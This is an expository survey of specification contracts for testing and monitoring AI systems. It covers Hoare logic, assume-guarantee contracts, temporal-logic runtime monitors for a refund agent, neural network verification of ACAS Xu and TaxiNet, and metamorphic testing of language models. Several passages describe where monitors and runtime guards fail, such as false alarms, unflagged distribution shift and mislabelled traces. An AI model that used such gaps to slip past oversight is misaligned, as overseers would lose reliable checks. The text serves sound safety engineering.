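# Specification contracts for testing and monitoring AI systems

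## What a contract is and why learned components complicate it

In software engineering, a specification contract pairs an assumption about a component's inputs or surroundings with a guarantee that the component must meet whenever the assumption holds. Programmers have written contracts for conventional code since the late 1960s. They use them to prove programs correct, generate tests and check programs while they run. Engineers now write them for components whose behaviour comes from training: neural networks, language models and agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions over several steps, usually by calling software tools.

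An online shop might use an AI agent for customer support. When a customer reports a broken kettle, the agent looks up the order, gets the approved refund amount from a policy service, and calls a payment tool. The shop wants the agent to refund only approved amounts. In a contract for this policy, the assumption is that the policy service supplies a valid approved amount, and the guarantee is that the agent's refunds on the order never total more than that amount. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses nearly the same policy to introduce ContrAgent, a system for supervising agents.

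### Preconditions, postconditions and blame

The simplest contracts cover one piece of code that runs and then stops. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) introduced the notation P {Q} R, now known as a Hoare triple. It means that if the precondition P is true before program Q starts, the postcondition R will be true when Q completes. For the shop's payment tool, P might be that the requested amount is no larger than the approved amount, and R that the customer has received exactly the requested amount.

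Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. While y is no larger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The proof relies on the invariant x = r + y × q, a statement that stays true throughout. It holds at the start, when r is x and q is 0, and each pass preserves it because adding 1 to q offsets subtracting y from r. When the loop stops, r is smaller than y, so q and r are the correct quotient and remainder.

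The proof needs no precondition, not even that y is nonzero. If y = 0, the program subtracts zero forever and never returns an answer, so it never violates the postcondition. Hoare states that the notation carries the proviso "that the program successfully terminates". Similarly, a support agent that hangs before it reaches the payment tool satisfies its postcondition only because it never finishes.

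Meyer (1992), in *Applying “Design by Contract”*, turned preconditions and postconditions into a way of dividing responsibility between programmers. His example is a courier in Paris. The client must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, no more than 2 metres in any dimension, and pay 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but owes nothing if the package is too heavy. Each side's obligation is the other's benefit. In software, if the precondition fails, the bug is in the calling code. If the precondition held and the postcondition fails, the bug is in the routine.

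Meyer concluded from this that a condition belongs either in the precondition or in a check inside the routine, never in both, because redundant checks add complexity and so create more places for errors. This rule works well when a programmer can fix the calling code. It works less well for a support agent, because some of the agent's input comes from customers, who haven't agreed to any precondition and may be lying. If the contract assumed that customers tell the truth, a customer who lied would correctly be at fault, but the shop would still lose money.

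### Contracts over whole runs

An agent acts many times in one session, so its contract has to cover the whole session. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, supplied a general definition, for industries such as aerospace and car-making in which different firms build the parts of one system. They start from runs, where a run is a full history of the values that a component's variables and connections take. The assumption A is a set of runs, and so is the guarantee G. An implementation M is the set of runs the component can produce. M satisfies the contract (A, G) exactly when

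M ∩ A ⊆ G, or equivalently M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A.

In words, every run of the component lies in G or outside A. Suppose the shop has approved €40, the policy service wrongly returns €400, and the agent refunds €400. The run lies outside A, so the agent has satisfied its contract even though the shop has lost €360.

The definition also makes it easy to write a useless contract, because every implementation passes if no run can satisfy A. Xiao and colleagues therefore check that each contract is compatible, meaning that some environment can meet the assumption, and consistent, meaning that some implementation can satisfy the contract. They also separate assumptions from triggers. "The policy service works" is an assumption, and if it fails, the agent is not held to the guarantee for that run. "The customer asks for a refund" is a trigger inside the guarantee, and it creates a duty when it happens. If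 a developer mistakenly puts the refund request in the assumption, the rest of the guarantee no longer applies to runs in which nobody asks for a refund.

One contract can also be stronger than another. Benveniste and colleagues say that a contract dominates another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. An agent that respects the approved amount on every order can replace one that a developer has cleared only for orders under €100, but the reverse swap is unsafe.

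### Generated tests and the oracle problem

A developer who cannot prove that a contract holds can look for a run that breaks it. Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, built a tool that does this automatically for Haskell programs. The developer writes a property, which is a function that returns true or false, and a generator, which produces random inputs. QuickCheck evaluates the property on 100 of them and prints the first input that makes it false. One of their examples is the mistaken law that reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each and joining them in the same order. The tool refuted it on the first test, with the lists [2] and [−2, 1]. MacIver (2018), in *Etymology of property-based testing*, traces the first use of the name "property-based testing" for this style to a 2006 paper on a version of the tool for Erlang.

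Many properties hold only under a condition. For example, inserting a number into a sorted list should give a sorted list, but this property doesn't cover unsorted lists. In contract terms, the condition is the assumption A and the property is the guarantee G. QuickCheck tests G only on inputs that satisfy A. It discards the others and keeps drawing until it has 100 that pass or has tried 1,000 candidates.

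When a property applies only under a condition, random tests can pass while rarely covering the interesting cases. Claessen and Hughes found this in their own tests of inserting a number into a sorted list. The property passed 100 times out of 100, but 43 of those tests used an empty list. In another batch, only 19 lists had more than one element. Short random lists are far more likely than long ones to be sorted by chance, so the condition had filtered out the longer, more interesting lists. They fixed this with a generator that builds sorted lists directly. A tester of the support agent would run into the same problem sooner, because random text almost never amounts to a refund request for a real order.

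Random inputs that cause a failure tend to be long, with mostly irrelevant content. To shrink such an input, the tool removes or simplifies parts of it, runs the test again, and keeps the smaller version if it still fails. Andy Gill, an early user, added a form of shrinking to the original tool, and newer versions did it automatically by the time of Hughes's *QuickCheck Testing for Fun and Profit* (2007). In one of Hughes's tests, of the Erlang service that registers running processes under names, a failing sequence of 41 commands shrank to a single request to unregister a name that no process held. The service was right to raise an error, and the test had exposed a missing precondition in the specification. Shrinking ends with a failure from which the tool can remove nothing more, which may not be the shortest possible one.

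All of this requires a way to tell good outputs from bad ones, which testers call an oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues survey ways to obtain one in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. They define a test oracle as a function that maps a sequence of inputs and observations to true or false, though it may be undefined for some sequences. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Postconditions make good oracles because checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. Where no such check exists, a person has to judge the output. The support agent needs both kinds of checking, since one line of code can compare a refund with the approved amount, but a person has to judge whether the agent explained a refusal honestly.

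### Rules about order, and the monitors that check them

Some requirements concern the order of events. These are checked against the trace, the ordered record of what happened in one execution. The support agent's trace might show that it looked up the order, requested approval, received approval for €40, refunded €40, and wrote to the customer. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about traces. Four of its operators cover most of what agents need.

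| Operator | Reading | Example for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| G p | always p | The refunded total never exceeds the approved amount |
| F p | eventually p | The customer receives a reply |
| X p | p at the next step | After a failed identity check, the next action passes the case to a person |
| p U q | p until q | No refund goes out until approval arrives |

(The operator G, for "globally", has nothing to do with the G of a guarantee; both letters are standard.)

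The formulas are stricter than their English glosses. In LTL, "no refund until approval" is true only if approval arrives, so a session in which the customer gives up and receives no refund violates it. A developer who only wants to ban early refunds has to add "or there is never a refund". The developer also has to choose what counts as a step. Xiao and colleagues count only the agent's own actions, so "next" skips the results that tools return.

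Leucker (2013) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. A runtime monitor reads the trace as it grows, when the rest of the session is still unknown, so a verdict of true or false isn't always possible. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, therefore uses three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. For example, if every refund request must eventually get a reply, the verdict after a request with no reply yet is inconclusive because the agent may still answer.

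The rule that refunds never exceed the approved amount is different, because once €60 has been refunded against an approval of €40, nothing later in the session can undo the violation. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) formalizes this contrast. A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a bad prefix, a finite beginning that no continuation can turn into a satisfying trace. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued into a trace that satisfies it. The refund limit is a safety property and the eventual reply is a liveness property. "No refund until approval" combines the two, because a refund before approval is a permanent violation, while a missing approval may still come.

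The distinction determines what a monitor can do. It can block a refund that would break the limit before the payment tool runs, but it can never declare the reply missing in an open-ended session. When a session ends, ContrAgent treats an unanswered request as a definite failure, but by then the monitor can't block anything. Liveness properties are still worth keeping because, as the newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, just as an agent that never issues refunds stays within the limit.

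### What changes when the component is learned

Hoare's paper opens with the claim that one can, in principle, deduce all the properties of a program from its text. This is only technically true of a trained model, in that its weights (the numbers set by training), the code that runs them and any random choices together determine the output. But no line among the weights corresponds to "refund at most the approved amount", and they contain no loop whose invariant a person could find by reading. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) concludes that proof before deployment is impractical for language models because they are opaque, non-deterministic and continually updated, and he recommends monitoring their visible behavior instead. His assessment is fair for language models but too pessimistic for small networks with a few numeric inputs, because engineers can verify some of these networks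 exhaustively.

Contracts on the code around a model do not ensure that the model itself behaves correctly. Khairunnesa, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?*, extracted 413 contracts for four machine-learning libraries from posts on the programming forum Stack Overflow. A typical one requires a program to fit a model to data before using it to make predictions. These are contracts in Meyer's sense, and they are useful because misusing such a library may produce statistically invalid results without a crash. But a program can satisfy all 413 and still contain a model that refunds the wrong amount.

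Variation in outputs undermines testing as well as proof. Language models usually sample at random from likely continuations, so the same request can produce a correct refund on one run and an excessive one on the next. A single pass therefore shows only that the agent can behave well on that input. Variation also makes shrinking, which reduces a failing conversation to a shorter one that still fails, less reliable. If a shortened conversation passes, the cut may have removed the cause of the failure, or the agent may have behaved correctly by chance.

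A program can check whether a refund exceeds €40, but a person or another model has to judge whether the customer asked for a refund or whether the agent's reply promised one, because that depends on what sentences mean. This person or model, called the labeller, makes mistakes, and a monitor that applies the contract correctly to a wrong label reaches a wrong verdict. Meaning can also change when someone writes the contract down. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. One benchmark in one formal language is weak evidence for an exact rate, but this kind of error is still worrying because a translation can be grammatical and run without errors while enforcing the wrong rule.

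Since a learned component will rarely meet its guarantee every time, a workable contract has to state how often. Let x be an input that arrives according to some input distribution D, and let y be what the model then produces, whether a single answer or a whole trace. The probabilistic clause is

Pr[G(x, y) | A(x)] ≥ θ, with x drawn from D and y from the model given x.

The guarantee must hold with probability at least θ among inputs that satisfy the assumption. This conditional probability can be very different from the probability that "A implies G" is true. The latter follows the earlier definition and counts every run that lies in G or outside A.

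Suppose a developer examines 1,000 conversations. In 100 of them the policy service supplies a valid approved amount, so A holds; the other 900 are about delivery dates and forgotten passwords. In 50 of the 100, the agent refunds too much. "A implies G" is true in the 900 conversations where A is false and in the 50 good refunds, which makes 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. The conditional guarantee holds in 50 out of 100, or 50%. The general relation is

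Pr[A implies G] = 1 − Pr[A] × (1 − Pr[G | A]).

The less often assumption A holds, the more the implication's success rate can overstate how often the guarantee holds when A does. If refunds came up in 1% of conversations, an agent that got every one of them wrong would still satisfy the implication in 99% of conversations. If A holds on a tenth of inputs, the implication would have to hold on 99.9% of all inputs to show that the guarantee holds on 99% of the inputs where A does.

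This doesn't affect the older theory, because the two measures agree when the requirement is perfection. If no possible run breaks the implication, then no run that satisfies A breaks G. The measures diverge once θ drops below 1. QuickCheck discards inputs that fail the condition, so it gives the conditional figure, which is the one a shop would care about.

The value also depends on the distribution of inputs as much as on the model. Suppose the agent handles full refunds correctly 99% of the time and partial refunds 60% of the time. If nine refund cases in ten are full refunds, it meets the guarantee in about 95% of cases. If a sale leads to more partial returns and the split becomes even, the figure falls below 80%, even though the model hasn't changed. Claessen and Hughes observed that random testing works best when test data follow the distribution of actual data. In a probabilistic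 clause, the rate is defined relative to that distribution, so tests on differently distributed data may estimate a different rate. Any estimate from a finite set of runs also needs a confidence interval.

The same θ can describe different patterns of failure. An agent that meets its guarantee 95% of the time may have a 5% chance of failing on each order, or it may always fail on 5% of orders. Running the agent again helps only in the first case, so testers need repeated runs on the same input as well as runs on many different inputs.

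Engineers can use the same contract for proofs, testing, monitoring and acceptance decisions. A proof shows that, within a stated model of the component and its environment, every run the component can produce satisfies G or violates A. In testing, engineers try chosen or generated inputs to find a run that satisfies A but violates G. A monitor checks a run in progress and, if it can block actions, can prevent some violations of safety properties. For an acceptance decision, engineers use the results of many runs to decide, with stated error rates, whether the component meets its guarantee often enough to release.

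## Two aircraft neural networks, one proved and one monitored

Engineers can prove a contract for a neural network if they can write the contract's assumption and guarantee as formulas over the network's inputs and outputs. They can do this for ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions, because its inputs are a few sensor readings. TaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image, and engineers can't write its assumption this way because no formula separates images of a taxiway from all other images. Instead, they measure how often the network is wrong, calculate how its mistakes would affect the aircraft, and monitor for conditions the measurements don't cover.

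### Five readings in, five scores out

The developers of ACAS Xu first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Networks that imitate the table need less than 3 megabytes, but a network could match the table at every point where someone compares them and still give bad advice between those points. Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue in *Reluplex* that no number of such tests can prove that a network with continuous inputs is free of faults. They built a tool, also called Reluplex, to supply the proof.

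The system has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 units in total. It takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction, its heading relative to the ownship (the aircraft receiving the advice), and the speeds of both. It returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn, and strong right turn. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

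Katz and colleagues published ten properties of these networks. The third covers a head-on encounter.

| Part of the contract | Condition |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away |
| | It lies within 0.06 radians (about 3.4°) of straight ahead |
| | Its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians (about 178°), so it is flying almost directly at the ownship |
| | The ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more, the intruder at 960 or more |
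| Postcondition | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score |

In this situation the network must not advise the ownship to continue as it is. Katz and colleagues checked the property on 42 of the 45 networks. They left out three that apply when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft are at least 60 seconds from losing vertical separation, presumably because continuing may then be right.

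The contract rules out only one absurd answer. In the situation it covers, the aircraft are closing at more than 1,900 feet per second and are less than a second from meeting, so even a strong turn of 3° per second would make little difference. Katz and colleagues left for later work the question of whether an aircraft that follows the network's advice avoids collisions.

### Proof by splitting cases

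To prove the contract, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it, meaning one that satisfies the precondition but gives "clear of conflict" a score no higher than any other advisory's. If no such input exists, the contract holds.

Each hidden unit, called a ReLU unit, computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's values and outputs max(0, z). The weighted sums and the contract's inequalities are linear. For linear constraints alone, the standard simplex algorithm either finds a solution or shows that there is none. The max function isn't linear, but it splits into two linear cases. The unit is either active, with z at least 0 and an output of z, or inactive, with z at most 0 and an output of 0.

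One could therefore choose a case for every unit, run simplex, and repeat for every combination of choices. With 300 units, that makes 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method escapes exponential growth in the worst case. Reluplex avoids most of the work in practice by putting off the choices:

1. It treats z and the output of each unit as separate variables, which may disagree for a while.
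2. It uses simplex steps to find values that satisfy all the linear constraints.
3. If some unit's output differs from max(0, z), it changes one of the two to match, and then repairs any linear constraint that this breaks.
4. If it has repaired the same unit five times, it splits the search into an active case and an inactive case.
5. As it goes, it uses the known range of each variable to narrow the ranges of others. A unit whose z can no longer be negative must be active, so it needs no split. If a variable's lowest allowed value rises above its highest, the current case is impossible and the search backs out of it.

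If the search finds values that satisfy every constraint, those values contain a counterexample. If it rules out every case, the contract is proved.

A network with one input x and two hidden units is enough to show both outcomes. The units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the output is their sum, |x|. Suppose the contract requires the output to stay below 1.5 whenever x is between −1 and 1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the ranges alone would allow a sum of up to 2. A single split on whether the first unit is active handles both units and proves that no violation exists. If the first unit is active, x is at least 0, so the second unit outputs 0 and the sum is x. If it is inactive, x is at most 0 and the sum is −x. In both cases, the sum is at most 1.

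Now suppose the contract requires the output to stay below 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues work through this search on the same network. Reluplex starts with every value at 0 and raises the output to 0.5, the lowest value that violates the contract. It then raises the first unit's output to 0.5 to make the sum correct, then that unit's z, and finally x. All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 is a counterexample, found without a split.

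Reluplex proved the head-on property for all 42 real networks in just under eight hours in total, with 52,080 splits. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the units determined all the others. But the tool ran out of time on the seventh property, which forbids strong turns when vertical separation is large. For the eighth, it found an input on which a network contradicted the lookup table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

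The second property requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. But the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, and the engineers decided that this was acceptable. The counterexample was correct, but the contract was too strict. Similarly, Hughes's test of the Erlang process registry exposed a missing precondition.

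### What current verifiers manage

Developers of such tools now compare them each year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Its ACAS Xu benchmark checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and each of the other six on one network, for a total of 186 questions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports a limit of 116 seconds per question.

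*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 questions in the latest round, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The 186 include the property on which Reluplex ran out of time. The leading tools compute linear upper and lower limits on each layer's values, usually on a graphics processor, and split the problem into cases only where these limits are too loose to settle the question.

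What verifiers can prove depends on more than a network's size. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved all 18 problems for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, each about limited changes to the pixels of one picture. It solved only 38 of 60 problems for much smaller image classifiers, which the organisers had chosen partly because earlier attempts had timed out.

Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong verdict or failed to back up a claimed violation. The winner made one such error, and an early prototype made 955. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made none in the main track, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that a language model wrote the code. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is harder to check, and the organisers eventually want to require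 tools to supply a proof that another program can verify.

Even running the network on a counterexample can be inconclusive, because computers round. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Many proofs ignore rounding and treat the network as exact arithmetic on real numbers. Reluplex itself rounds, and Katz and colleagues warn that their safeguards don't guarantee soundness. How far a proof can be trusted therefore depends on how closely the network in the proof matches the one in the aircraft.

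The competition includes one language benchmark, which represents sentences, such as users asking a chatbot whether it is a robot, as lists of 30 numbers called embeddings. A box encloses the embeddings of several rewordings of each sentence, and the question is whether a small classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. Two tools settled all 1,080 questions in 2026, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. These results are exact for the boxes, but a reworded sentence may fall outside its box, and a counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces.

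### No violations, or few violations

A verifier looks for a single violation anywhere in the region that the precondition describes. Quantitative verification asks what fraction of inputs violate the property, and estimates it by sampling. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, built a tool for this, PROVERO. The user chooses an input distribution, a limit r on the violation rate, a margin η and an error probability δ. If p is the true violation rate, PROVERO guarantees that

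Pr[it answers "yes, within the limit"] ≥ 1 − δ when p ≤ r,

Pr[it answers "no"] ≥ 1 − δ when p > r + η.

Between r and r + η, either answer is acceptable. PROVERO only needs to draw independent inputs and run the network on them, so it also works on networks that are large, have secret weights, or produce random outputs.

With a limit of 10%, a margin of 0.1 percentage points and an error probability of 1%, the simplest method needs more than 55 million samples. Baluta and colleagues estimate that this would take over 1,000 hours of processor time for one large image classifier. Halving the margin quadruples the number of samples. PROVERO avoids most of this computation by using a series of hypothesis tests, which a later section explains.

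Random testing and complete verification can give opposite impressions of the same network. Suppose an ACAS Xu network gave bad advice only in a region that spans 1% of the range of each of its five inputs. The region would fill one ten-billionth of the input space. A million uniformly random samples would all miss it 99.99% of the time, and a tester would be right to report that violations are rare. A complete verifier with enough time would return an input from the region.

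Which answer matters depends on where the inputs come from. If aircraft on a busy route regularly met at that distance and angle, their inputs would fall in the pocket far more often than one time in ten billion. An attacker who controlled the intruder could aim for it. A measured rate is specific to the distribution that produced the samples, but a proof that no violation exists means the rate is zero for every distribution of inputs that satisfy the precondition.

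A worst case can also mislead, because one counterexample doesn't show how common violations are. Baluta and colleagues compare two image classifiers. The first looks more robust because its nearest misclassified image is further from the original, but it misclassifies more of the images nearby. Some defences against attack add random noise to an image many times and take the most common label. The second classifier is better for these defences, because they depend on how many nearby images are misclassified rather than how close the nearest one is.

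*SOCRATES* (Pham, Li and Sun, 2020) puts both kinds of question into one platform. The user describes the network and the property in a file and then picks an engine. One engine estimates, with a stated statistical confidence, whether the property holds. Another uses optimization to search for a counterexample. In the paper's example, the property is that a handwritten 7 keeps its label when each pixel changes by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The search took about a second to find a changed image that the network no longer classified as a 7. If it had found nothing, that would not have proved the property. It would not have bounded the violation rate either, because the engine doesn't sample at random.

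### TaxiNet and the missing precondition

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. It takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers, and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its angle to the line in degrees. A controller uses the estimates to steer, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues studied two requirements from their industrial partner. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35° of its direction.

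Ideally, a contract for the network would require an estimate close to 2 metres left whenever the image shows the taxiway from 2 metres left of the line. The postcondition is easy to write, but the precondition is hard because the same position produces different images in sun, rain and shadow, and almost all combinations of an image's 216,000 numbers show no taxiway. A verifier could still prove that slight changes to the pixels of one photograph barely change the estimate, but the proof would not apply to a different airport.

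A perception contract avoids the problem by describing the world instead of the image. It might assume that the aircraft is on the taxiway in daylight, and guarantee that the estimate is within 1 metre and 5° of the truth. Engineers can then analyse the controller separately, assuming that any error within those bounds may occur at any moment. Finding bounds that are both true and useful is difficult. TaxiNet's heading estimates are off by 7.86° on average, so they break a 5° bound. Wider bounds are easier to meet, but they make it harder to show that the controller can handle the errors.

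Proving such a bound also requires a model of the camera. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses an image generator, a second network that takes the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, and draws a view of the taxiway. The generator and an image-based taxiing controller together form one network with four inputs, small enough to verify. Each question is whether the controller's output stays within a fixed margin of a simple linear formula. In 2026, nine tools settled all 60 questions, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. The proofs cover every image that the generator can draw within the stated ranges. A verifier cannot determine whether real cameras produce only such images, because that is an empirical question.

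### From error rates to the risk of leaving the taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of measured error rates. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and sorted positions into five classes and headings into three. The results for heading were as follows.

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
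| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They used these rates to build a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and chance. At each step, the model draws an estimated position and heading at random, using the rates for the true position and heading. The controller's rules turn the estimate into an action (straight on, left or right), which determines the next true state. A program called PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

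The risk over the first two moves can be worked out by hand. An aircraft that starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, should continue straight. With the published rates, it does so only 61% of the time, and mistakenly turns right 27% of the time and left 12%. After a mistaken right turn, there is a 3.7% chance that a second error turns it further right, which in this coarse model takes it past 35°. The risk of turning too far within two moves is therefore 27% × 3.7%, or about 1%. Mistaken left turns add almost nothing to this risk because TaxiNet is much better at recognising a left heading, a difference that the overall heading accuracy of 70% does not show.

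PRISM handles 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second, but it treats the measured rates as exact even though they come from a finite set of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the final risk, but they couldn't get beyond four steps within two hours. Those intervals don't account for errors that never occurred in the data, such as mistaking a left heading for a right one. An error with zero cases in 2,101 images could still have a true rate of about one in a thousand.

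A more serious weakness is that the chain draws the error at each step independently. If glare on wet tarmac causes one wrong estimate, it will probably cause another at the next step, because the two images are nearly the same. Repeated errors in one direction can push an aircraft off a taxiway, so a model that treats errors as independent may understate the risk.

### Checking each image before using it

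Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules that link the values of certain hidden units in the network to estimates that are off by more than 1 metre or 5°, and used them as a run-time guard. If an image triggers a rule, the system discards it and takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row it aborts. The guard passed 82.1% of the images. Accuracy on those was 76% for heading, up from 70%, and 66% for position, up from 62%. With the new rates, the risk of turning too far within two moves falls from about 1% to about 0.4%.

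Such a check can be judged by the share of bad cases it catches and the share of good cases it rejects. Judged by heading class alone, the guard discarded 1,143 of the 3,333 images that TaxiNet misread (34%) and 840 of the 7,775 that it read correctly (11%). These figures are a partial measure because the rules also target errors in position and errors too small to change the class. Still, TaxiNet gives the wrong heading class for about a quarter of the images that pass.

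The predicted abort rate also depends on failures being independent. In the published model, the system aborts after ten failures in a row, which would happen about three times in 100 million if each image failed independently with probability 17.9%. In fog, ten failures in a row would be unsurprising. Aborting would then be the right response, but it would happen far more often than the model predicts.

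### When the light changes

Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their results assume that the distribution of images stays fixed and that the test images are a representative sample of it. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) shows how much a change in the images can matter by comparing TaxiNet in bright and dark conditions. If we count only the four states that the paper prints, the network correctly classified 91% of bright images of a centred, straight aircraft, but only 44% of dark ones. It classified most of the remaining dark images as showing a turned aircraft. For an aircraft off to one side but pointing straight, accuracy fell from 85% in bright images to 11% in dark ones.

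A risk calculated from bright images does not apply after sunset, because the contract's assumption no longer holds. The assumption also failed in the refund example, when the policy service returned the wrong amount.

If engineers know which conditions to expect, they can measure the error rates in each. The same paper treats a journey as a series of scenarios and looks for a precondition that limits the probability of failure in the next scenario to ε, whichever it is. A solver then checks that an aircraft that gets through any scenario still meets the precondition afterwards. If the check fails, the engineers try again with a larger ε. If it succeeds, the precondition is an invariant, like the one in Hoare's division program, and the aircraft gets through n scenarios in any order with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 1% and ten scenarios, that is about 90%.

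This works only for conditions that someone has measured. For the rest, engineers can add a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs, which amounts to checking the contract's assumption while the system runs. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues divide such a monitor into two parts. One part computes a measurement from the input or the network's internal values, such as how far an image lies from the training images. The other checks whether the measurement is within an accepted range, and its verdict can trigger a fallback such as stopping the aircraft or calling an operator. The method can be used in operation because no one has to know the correct output for the new image.

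Developers test these monitors on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also rejects more familiar ones. To summarize performance across all thresholds, developers often report the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A monitor that does well on this measure can still raise many false alarms in use. If one image in a thousand is unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others, fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct.

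The test set matters here as well. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest altering images artificially and checking that the monitor flags them, which is much easier than collecting and labelling new ones. But a monitor that detects added noise may not detect dusk. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs can also flag images that the network handles correctly and miss ones that it gets wrong. TaxiNet may be right about an unfamiliar image, and it got the heading wrong in 30% of the images in its own test set, which such a monitor would probably not flag.

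## Testing language models by changing the input and comparing the answers

Păsăreanu and colleagues needed thousands of labelled images to measure how often TaxiNet was wrong. Text for testing a language model is easy to find, but someone has to write the right answer for each test, and many requests have more than one right answer. Testers can avoid much of this work by comparing a model's answers to two related inputs. If a customer rewrites a polite refund request as a curt one, the refund shouldn't change, and a tester can check that without knowing the correct amount.

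### From CheckList to metamorphic relations

CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu, Guestrin and Singh published in 2020, made this style of testing familiar to people who build language software. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, credit it with exposing basic failures in commercial systems. It has three types of test:

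- A minimum functionality test is a simple input with a known answer. If the policy service approves €40 for a broken kettle, the support agent should refund €40.
- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter. If the customer's name changes, the refund should stay the same.
- A directional expectation test changes something that should matter and limits which way the answer may move. If the approved amount falls to €30, the refund must not rise.

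Invariance and directional expectation tests are both examples of metamorphic relations. According to Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed testing with such relations in 1998, for software in general. If f is the system under test, a metamorphic relation has the form

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n at least 2.

Whenever the input relation Rᵢ holds between the inputs, the output relation Rₒ must hold between the outputs. In Terragni's example, a program squares numbers, so if one input is the negative of the other, the outputs must be equal. This is a contract with Rᵢ as its assumption and Rₒ as its guarantee. But it covers at least two runs, so a monitor that reads a single trace can't check it.

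A metamorphic relation usually demands less than correctness. An agent that refunds €400 to everyone passes the test with the changed name.

### One test, step by step

LLMorph is a tool that runs such tests on language models. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026), in *LLMORPH*, walk through a test of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model:

1. The source input is a short passage and a question. The passage gives "cirque" as the name for the area in which a glacier forms. The question asks which geological features glaciers form.
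2. The tool transforms the source input into a follow-up input. Here it adds random spaces, which should not change the answer.
3. The tool calls the model twice with the same instructions, once for each input. The instructions tell the model to use only the passage and to write "unknown" if it can't answer. The model answers "unknown" to the source input and "cirque" to the follow-up.
4. The tool compares the answers. It uses a small language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treats two answers as equivalent if their similarity is at least 0.8. These two are not, so the tool reports a violation.

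Cho and colleagues say that "unknown" is the right answer because glaciers don't form cirques. Glaciers do carve cirques, but the passage doesn't mention this, so "unknown" is still right under the instructions. The test works even if the tester has the geology wrong, because the added spaces don't change the question and so the two answers can't both be right.

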